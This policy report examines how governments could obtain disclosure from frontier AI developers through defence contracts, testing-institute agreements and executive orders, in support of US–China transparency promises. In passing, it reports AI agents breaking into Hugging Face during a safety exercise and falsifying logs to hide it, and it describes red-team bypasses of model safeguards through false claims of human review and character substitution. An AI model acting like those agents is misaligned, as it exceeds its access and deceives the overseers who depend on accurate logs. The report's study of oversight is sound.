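# Using government contracts and security partnerships to obtain disclosure from frontier AI developers

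## Why a state's promise of transparency depends on private AI companies

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Governments have begun to discuss the dangers of these models with one another, and a promise to share information is among the easier things one government could offer another. But a government can only share what it has, and the developers hold most of what a rival state would want to know. A legislature can require them to disclose it. Without such a law, the government has to get the information by agreement. It has some bargaining power because it is also the developers' customer and security partner.

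### Confidence-building measures

In a confidence-building measure, one state gives another information or access to reduce mistrust, usually without limiting what either may build. The idea became popular during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI hosted with a security lab at Berkeley, gives examples that include hotlines for nuclear crises, reports on arms transfers, invitations to watch military exercises, and exchanges of data on troop movements. Such measures are often voluntary, and a state can amend or drop them more easily than a treaty, which makes them easy to start between states that distrust each other.

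In May 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice had to give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The agreement did not limit testing, but it made each side's radar crews less likely to mistake the other's test for an attack.

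Very few people have to cooperate for that notice to go out. The missile belongs to the armed forces. The officers who set the launch date work for the government that signed, and their superiors can order them to report it. None of these people has a commercial reason to delay or a legal right to refuse. If the notice never arrives, the other state knows that the government that signed is responsible.

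### Where the facts about frontier AI lie

None of this applies to frontier AI. Shoker and colleagues point out that most developers of large models are non-government entities, and conclude that many measures will have to involve people outside government. They add that either the companies or the relevant government bodies can carry out the measures. That is less true of a promise between states than of publishing a safety report, because the government making the promise depends on the company for the information.

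A developer knows when its next large training run will begin and how many chips it will use. It also knows what its tests for dangerous capabilities found, including the results it chose not to publish, and it has the logs that show what a misbehaving model did. Its government may learn something from satellite pictures, which show data centres, and from export licences, which show where some chips went, but neither reveals much about when a training run will start or what the logs contain.

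Some research on verifying AI agreements sets this difficulty aside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) envisions a future in which states are involved in the major AI projects, and examines how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. In that case, much of the difficulty would disappear, because each government would be describing a project it was involved in. The difficulty remains large today, and diplomats have already run into it in 2026.

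### The US–China dialogue of 2026

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the US, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House called much the same outcome the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

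The US and China had not yet settled what counts as an incident or who would staff each end of the line. In November the channel was still under construction, judging by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing and, when they asked what that meant, said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem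 hovořil*.

A single newspaper report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the 27th as the date of the exchange due by November. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they told each other. The channel is best treated as agreed in principle but not yet shown to work.

Even if the United States and China completed their AI incident channel, each government would need information from its own AI companies to share through it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Gilad Abiri likewise argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November 2026, that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do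 before they release a system.

### Three routes and three kinds of obligation

A government that has no reporting law, or does not want one, can still try to get the information by three routes:

- **Defence and intelligence contracts.** A ministry or agency that buys a model can write duties to report into the deal.
- **Testing agreements.** A developer can let a government testing institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examine its models and discuss the results.
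- **Purchasing terms.** A government can make disclosure a standard condition for selling AI to any of its departments.

How firmly any of these binds a company depends on the legal form. This applies, for example, to the sentence "The developer will give the government a summary of its dangerous-capability tests before release."

A contract term requiring a developer to provide a summary before releasing a model is enforceable because both sides agreed to it and each gave something in return. If the developer doesn't provide the summary, the government can withhold payment, end the deal or claim damages. Those remedies punish the breach but may not produce the summary before the model is released. The duty also covers only the companies that signed, and normally only while the contract runs.

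In a non-binding memorandum, the same sentence records an intention that no court will enforce. Either side can stop when it likes, though it will lose some goodwill. Companies may sign more readily because the memorandum doesn't bind them. Lawyers call both kinds of document an "agreement", so one has to read the wording to see whether it creates obligations.

A statute places a duty to disclose on every company that fits its description, whether or not the company agrees. A regulator can impose the penalties the law provides, and the duty lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The difficulty is getting enough votes to pass the statute.

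Another state normally cannot enforce any of these. A contract between a developer and its own government gives a foreign government no claim against the developer, and the promise between the two governments, if it is an ordinary confidence-building measure, is usually political rather than legal. The foreign state therefore relies on the other government's promise and on whatever ties the company to that government.

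### A sample promise

A concrete promise makes it possible to test each of these ties. The one below is an invention, and no government has made it. State A tells State B that it will:

1. give notice before any training run above a stated amount of computing;
2. summarise dangerous-capability test results before a model's release;
3. report serious loss-of-control incidents within 72 hours;
4. admit a visit to a development site.

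Like the missile notice, the promise limits nothing. It is milder than much of what researchers have proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the estimate it cites, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size already completed. Part 1 of the sample promise requires only notice and leaves the threshold open. A low threshold would give State B a fairly full picture of State A's industry, while a high one would let a developer avoid giving notice by staying just below it.

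State B would also want a way to check that nobody had left out a run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. An outside party tests the register, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a forbidden run. For example, a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second needs about 278,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand such chips need a little under twelve days. If the register leaves fewer than 278,000 chip-hours unexplained, they are not enough for a hidden run of that size. Scher and Thiergart still judge the overall task difficult, partly because developers may learn to spread one run over many small sites. The register also belongs to the data centre's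 operator, for now usually a company.

Part 2 goes beyond what the two governments have discussed in public. Bessent expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported. Government testing staff could describe such practices without naming any product, but results for a particular model have to come from its developer or from a testing institute to which the developer gave access. State B would then have to check that the model tested was the model released, and that the tests measured something useful. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that secure hardware might help confirm which model was tested, but they considered the science of evaluation too young to establish many of the properties that matter.

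The third part depends on which incidents require notice and how soon it must be given. In 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for a notice would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which plainly covers the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the break-in might not meet that standard.

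It is also hard to decide when the 72-hour deadline should start. A developer may need days to work out that its agents caused an incident, especially if the agents falsify logs, as those at Hugging Face tried to do. If the 72 hours run from the event, State A could break its promise before anyone at the company knew about the incident. If they run from discovery, State A avoids this problem, but State B has to accept the company's account of when it found out. Either way, the developer needs a deadline shorter than 72 hours for telling its own government, so that the government has time to check the report before sending it to State B.

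Part 4 needs the least technology. Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections could begin immediately, provided that the inspectors can get into the building. A government can open an air base to foreign officers on its own authority, but a private laboratory or data centre has an owner, and possibly a landlord and other tenants, who may all object.

### Four conditions

State A can keep this promise only if four things are true together.

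Every developer has to agree, because Part 1 covers *any* training run above the threshold. If four out of five report their runs and the fifth does not, State B has no assurance about the developer that may worry it most.

State A's arrangement with the companies has to last as long as its promise of transparency. The promise may have no end date, but a contract runs for a fixed term and a memorandum lasts only while both sides want it to. A new government may also want different things from the same companies.

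A state can keep a promise of transparency only if it is free to share the information. A diplomat's promise to a foreign state does not release what a company has told its own government in confidence or under security classification. Triolo thought the durability of a US–China incident channel would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A developer that expects its reports to reach a rival power has a strong reason to put less in them.

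State B also has to believe what it is told, and statements between the US and Chinese governments can be hard to rely on. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

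If each of the four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence is probably too generous, because what helps with one condition can hurt another. For example, a large defence contract gives a government leverage over a developer, but it also tends to bring secrecy rules and gives a rival state a reason to regard the developer as part of that government's military.

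## What defence and intelligence contracts oblige AI companies to reveal

A defence contract for an AI model covers what the military may do with the model, such as using it to help choose targets, and what the company must tell the government. Sometimes it also covers what the government will tell the company. Most of the public argument in the United States has been about how the military may use the model, but State A's sample promise depends on the terms about sharing information. Less is publicly known about those terms, because the US government has released few of the contracts and has blacked out large parts of the ones it released.

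### The awards of 2025

In June 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) hired OpenAI to develop prototypes of military AI (Breaking Defense, 2025). By mid-July it had made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four companies.

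The department has committed far less than that. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database entry for the OpenAI agreement, shows total obligations of about $2 million as of March 2026. An amendment had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the recorded value by one dollar. The entries for Anthropic, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and Google, HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, show $1,999,998 each. The journalist Poulson noticed that OpenAI's $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command staff was bigger than its "$200 million" one. A company would therefore lose little if the department withheld payment under one of these agreements. Any real leverage comes from the sales the company hopes to make later.

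The wording of the awards became public through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained. In all four agreements, an information-sharing provision commits the companies to brief the Pentagon on how their frontier models perform, current and likely uses, and where they expect the technology to go. The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meant to prevent strategic surprise from the next generation of models. Their engineers and policy staff were to join the military in tabletop exercises, which rehearse a situation as a game. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI.

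The department could in turn give the companies test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI.

The risk forecasting comes closest to what State B would want. In a frank forecast, a developer could warn the department months ahead that it expects its next model to be dangerous in some new way. But the passages The Intercept quotes don't specify how much detail a company must give. A briefing on "frontier AI model performance" could contain every result of a dangerous-capability test, or only a few slides of benchmark scores. The passages also don't require a company to announce a training run or hand over its logs. The government later added other deliverables but blacked out their descriptions, and some of those may require more.

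Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts so far offer little evidence and tend to stress risks that serve the companies' interests. She also sees a conflict of interest in letting a company report on the dangers of its own product. That objection would matter more to a foreign government, which would get the forecast second-hand and could not question the people who wrote it.

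### Why the legal form matters

The department made the OpenAI award, like the other three, as an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype. In an ordinary US defence purchase, the contracting officer must insert standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement (DFARS). An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules, so a standard duty to report applies only if the two sides write it in.

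The templates show how negotiable the terms can be. DARPA's *Agreement Number HR0011-XX-3-XXXX*, a model agreement from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invites companies to return a marked-up copy and states that the final terms will differ from award to award. A template for prototype projects, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, has a separate attachment for the reports the company must deliver. A department could use that attachment to ask for notice of training runs, though the company could strike the request out.

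This form has become common. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice study, cite official figures that put the department's spending through such agreements at $1.8 billion in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the department to default to this form or one other fast-track method when it acquires software. Toh and Ayoub object that the agreements escape many of the oversight rules that protect taxpayers and leave companies more room to keep the rights to technology the government has paid for.

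### The classified-network agreements of 2026

In early 2026 the department wanted to extend the prototype work to its classified networks. Anthropic's model Claude already ran on them through an arrangement with the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal unless it banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. xAI reached an agreement in February, and OpenAI signed one on 27 February.

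OpenAI's classified deal appears to be an amendment to its 2025 agreement, in which case the standard clauses do not automatically apply to it. Under the 27 February version, OpenAI places engineers inside the military, including with the commands that run operations. The government completely redacted a section titled "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but in September it was still waiting for the government to release those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

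OpenAI's deliverables also include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". A company that tests a model for a customer would normally report the results, so this may be a real source of information for the department. The item became known through a dispute over how often the models would refuse requests. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), one version of the contract defined "mission models" as having "minimal refusal rates", and both sides had signed a paper on 6 February consenting to that version. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the outlet to disregard that confirmation, and days later called the document a non-final version. In the February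 text that followed, everything under the testing heading is blacked out.

If the government's own lawyer could not easily tell which text was in force, a foreign state would be very unlikely to find out from the documents alone.

Google's agreement followed in late April and was already in the press when the department announced a larger group of deals on 1 May. The correct total, including Google, is eight companies, listed in the War Department's updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* counts six because it lists Google separately. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, gives seven, the number in the department's first release that morning. The department added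 Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) recorded.

Only some of the eight companies are frontier developers. OpenAI and Google plainly are, and SpaceX is because it now includes xAI. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had not publicly released any model by July. Anthropic is not among the eight, so even the department's widest set of deals leaves out a developer that the sample promise would have to cover.

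The announcement also came before some of the contracts were final. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalising the details. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, US senator Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the permission for lawful use. She asked for the full text and whether the terms were the same for all eight companies. If the department has not given Congress these details, it can hardly cite the contracts to a foreign government as evidence of what it is entitled to know.

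### Terms on use

The department prefers an "any lawful use" term, and the May announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which reproduces part of the contract, shows how the company combined that standard with its own limits. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

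That limit is only as strict as the rules it refers to, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the limit. The Intercept reads the deal as ultimately permitting any use that the government considers legal.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the original announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Intelligence contracts are even harder to study. Breaking Defense mentions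 reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the administration's attempt to ban the company, but does not describe the terms.

None of these limits requires OpenAI to tell the department anything. Even a very strict ban on surveillance could leave the government unaware of what the company will train next.

### Terms on information

Five kinds of contract term could give a defence customer information. Most date from a time when the government paid for weapons to be built, and they are poorly suited to privately financed AI models.

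Technical-data rights determine what the government may do with the documents, designs and software that a contractor produces or delivers. Under the ordinary DFARS rules, these rights depend largely on who paid for development. The government gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything, and much narrower ones if the company did. Frontier developers have mostly financed their own models, so the department starts with narrower rights. For commercial software, it normally accepts the licence that the company offers to other customers. In August 2025 the department issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, describes the aim as securing the rights needed to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system over its life. The department could hold all of those rights and never see a dangerous-capability test, because a right to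 copy a document is useless unless the company has to deliver it.

Test and evaluation duties concern whether a system does its job. OpenAI's published terms cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. Experimental and research projects may need no testing or risk assessment, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, and the 2025 awards were for prototypes. The department also struggles to use the powers it has. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, which found that contractors often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the department lacked suitable staff and tools and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees testing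 of major weapons systems.

Audit rights mainly cover financial records. For some large contracts without enough price competition, a company must certify its cost data, which can include a detailed breakdown of labour costs and recent invoices. An auditor might be able to estimate the size of a training run from a developer's computing bills, but the government rarely gets such data from AI companies because other transaction agreements and sales of commercial products are exempt from certification. With some exceptions, the statute on prototype agreements requires a clause giving Congress's auditor access to records when total payments exceed $5 million. Its application to the 2025 awards may depend on whether the threshold is compared with their stated value of $200 million or the $2 million committed.

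Cleared engineers are company employees with security clearances who work at the customer's site. They can explain why a model fails at a task, and officers who work with them every day may learn things that no report contains. But the engineers owe the company confidentiality, and OpenAI probably learns more about the military from their posting than the military learns about OpenAI's laboratory.

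The fifth term looks most like the sample promise. DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours if it affects protected defence information or a system that holds it. The contractor must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, give the department access for forensic analysis on request, and impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle the information. The 72 hours run from discovery, one of the two possible starting points for Part 3 of the sample promise.

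However, this clause protects the department's secrets from intruders and does not deal with AI systems that misbehave. Agents running on OpenAI models broke into another company, Hugging Face. No matter how serious that loss of control was, OpenAI would have had to report it under this clause only if the agents had also compromised a system containing protected defence information.

The five terms apply differently to a finished commercial model that the department rents as a service and to work under an other transaction agreement:

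| Term | Commercial model bought as a service | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical-data rights | Usually the company's normal licence, without the model's internal files | Negotiable, and the company can keep more than usual |
| Test and evaluation | The customer can test the service from outside | Only what the two sides write in |
| Audit | Exempt from certified cost data | Exempt from certified cost data; access for Congress's auditor above $5 million, with exceptions |
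| Cleared engineers on site | An optional extra | Optional; OpenAI's agreement includes them |
| 72-hour cyber report | Applies if the company's systems hold protected defence information, except in purely off-the-shelf purchases | Only if the two sides write it in |

### One deployment, from signature to daily use

OpenAI's agreement is the best documented, so it is the easiest to trace from signing to use by an analyst. For the last step, *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how AI systems on classified data generally work, so OpenAI's arrangement may differ.

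1. On 16 June 2025 the prototype agreement begins. The department sees the price and the list of things that OpenAI must deliver. It has learned nothing yet about the models.
2. During the prototype work, the department sees how OpenAI's models handle military tasks. It also hears the promised briefings and takes part in the exercises on future risks.
3. On 27 February 2026 the two sides extend the agreement to classified networks. The department may now be entitled to test results for the "mission models", and to whatever the blacked-out oversight section provides.
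4. OpenAI makes the model available through a cloud service. The department sees a working product and, when OpenAI's safety software blocks a request, a refusal. The published terms give it neither the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) nor the rules by which the safety software decides.
5. An analyst types a question. The software searches a closed library of documents that this analyst is cleared to read, passes the relevant passages to the model and displays the answer. The analyst sees the answer and nothing of how the model produced it. Operators often set such systems to erase the exchange when the session ends.

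Other companies may learn things at the fifth step that the department does not. German mentions Arize AI, a firm that tests and monitors such systems for errors and invented answers. A supplier that has no contract with the developer may therefore hold a record of how often a model fails on real work, and the department would have to ask for it separately.

The briefings and risk exercises at the second step are the only known point at which the department is promised information about models that do not exist yet, and all later steps concern finished products.

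### OpenAI checks the government

Under OpenAI's published terms, the company does much of the checking on the government, although defence ministries normally inspect their contractors. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around the model that filters requests and answers. It also runs and updates the classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. OpenAI says this allows it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Security-cleared OpenAI researchers stay involved, and the company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

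For this to work, OpenAI's software has to process the military's requests to the model. The arrangement may well restrain misuse, but it gives the department no stated right to inspect the classifiers, or to learn how often they block something and what they miss. If State B asked how well the safeguards worked, the department would have to ask OpenAI, unless the blacked-out oversight section gives it a right to find out for itself.

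The customer knows little about how a developer made its model, and the developer can supply it for war without learning how the customer used it. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic's model, Claude, had reached the classified networks through Palantir. OpenAI may see more of how its models are used because it directly controls its safety software.

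A planned working group might narrow the gap. OpenAI wrote in March that the department planned to bring together leaders from the frontier developers, the cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff, and expected the group to discuss emerging AI capabilities. Officials could then ask several developers the same question at once, which no single contract allows. But OpenAI described the group as a place for "ongoing dialogue" and did not mention any duty to answer.

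## Agreements between AI developers and government testing institutes

A testing institute can examine the model itself, often before release, and run its own experiments, whereas a military customer usually sees only the finished product and the developer's briefings. Testing agreements therefore best suit Part 2 of the sample promise, in which State A summarises dangerous-capability results before a model is released.

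American developers can give their government early access to their models in two ways. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has had testing agreements since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump added a second process by executive order and gave the NSA the leading role.

### From signature to published result

The first CAISI agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and CAISI has renegotiated the earlier partnerships. NIST announced the new agreements without publishing their text, so outsiders can't check whether any of them creates a legally enforceable duty. It is safest to assume that a developer could withdraw at any time.

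Once it has signed, the developer gives CAISI access to a model. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests*, a Reuters summary from May 2026, collected what each company had said about its side of the deal:

| Developer | What it has said it shares with CAISI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of its model for defensive cybersecurity; earlier, work on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent |
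| Anthropic | Released and unreleased models, with detailed documents on known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms |
| Google DeepMind | Its "proprietary models" and data |
| Microsoft | Shared datasets and workflows for assessing advanced models; it named no model |
| xAI | No reply to Reuters |

Five companies with similar agreements may be sharing quite different things. A government would learn a good deal from Anthropic's documents about how the company's safeguards work, but it might learn nothing about Microsoft's next model from Microsoft's datasets.

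NIST says developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers measure what the models can do. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot to write an attack on a power company's software and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have written the attack. With the safeguard removed, the tester sees roughly what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way past its refusals.

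CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and attempts to corrupt the data used to train American models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of its tests of model ability, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with the institute, now called CAISSI. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

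State A could easily share a score like that with State B, but State B would have trouble checking it. Scale keeps the questions secret because models do misleadingly well on tests they have seen before. If State A showed State B the questions to prove that the test was serious, it would risk spoiling the test.

In other tests, researchers try to bypass the safeguards. CAISI's researchers got around Anthropic's safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had fixed both weaknesses. Working with OpenAI, CAISI found a weakness in the security of ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

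The results reach some parts of the government outside CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so officials can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, but this makes the findings harder to share.

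Developers are not obliged to act on the institutes' findings, and NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". A company has good reason to fix a security flaw that lets attackers take over its customers' accounts, but less reason to delay a launch because officials are concerned about a model's score on a chemistry test.

The public sees very little of this testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased leading models, but NIST's announcement did not list them. The institute has since stopped publishing its research, according to a November AP report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the findings could now be softened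 to suit the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more money.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In a CNN report, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that big companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). With these resources, CAISI can check selected claims by developers, but it would struggle to produce an independent pre-release summary for every major model, which Part 2 of the sample promise requires.

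### Incidents, and the evaluators the companies choose

CAISI has also begun to deal with incidents, the subject of Part 3. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. The practices cover agents that go wrong during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

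The practices define a "control incident" as one in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Diplomats could borrow this definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. Unlike the defence department's 72-hour reporting clause, the new definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in.

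However, the definition of a control incident awkwardly excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent with a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because the agencies treat what the agent does next as instructed. State B might care a great deal about such a case, especially if the victim was in its territory. A developer would also have to find out why the agent acted before knowing whether the definition applied.

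OpenAI has promised private evaluators more access than any company is publicly known to have given CAISI. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. The evaluators can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to OpenAI's engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and reward), and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

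State B would like much of this information, but the evaluators hold it under agreements with OpenAI, and the government isn't a party to them. OpenAI expects public reports to follow, which would help because anyone can read them without approval from Washington. But AP points out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role remains for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government needs to see the evidence itself before vouching for a result to another state.

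### The access process under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for "covered frontier models".

A developer can first ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The 30 days are therefore counted back from this limited early release, which may come some time before the public one.

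Several departments share the work:

- **The NSA**, part of the Department of Defense, helps to design the process and decides which models it covers.
- **The Treasury** is one of the three lead designers. It also heads a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.
- **CISA** acts for the Department of Homeland Security as the third lead designer, and the NSA has to consult it about which models to cover.
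- **Commerce**, through NIST, is among the bodies that the designers have to consult.

NIST is not on the list of those the NSA must consult before it designates a model, so the department with the most experience of testing agreements has one of the weaker formal roles. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a think-tank paper from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers.

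The order is also narrower than Part 2 of the sample promise. Its test concerns cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon. And because access is tied to a planned release, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the 30 days applied.

### What has happened since August

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it to the industry at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and the companies agreed to the arrangement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The White House chose not to publish the document, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended the briefings.

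Accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describe some of the process. Officials from several agencies review each model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework briefly restricts a company's internal use of its model, which goes further than disclosure.

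The administration also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to launch as possible. That makes sense for testing, because officials can be more confident that the model they tested is the one the public will get. But it does not help with Part 1 of the sample promise, because the main training run may have ended months before a model is nearly ready for launch.

The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* notes that this exempts the Chinese developers whose models compete with the best American ones. The exclusion also applies to any open-weight models that American companies release. A foreign government could download such a model and test it, so the gap matters less after release than before. But State A's promise concerns the period before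 release, and under this framework State A could not keep it for a developer that publishes its weights.

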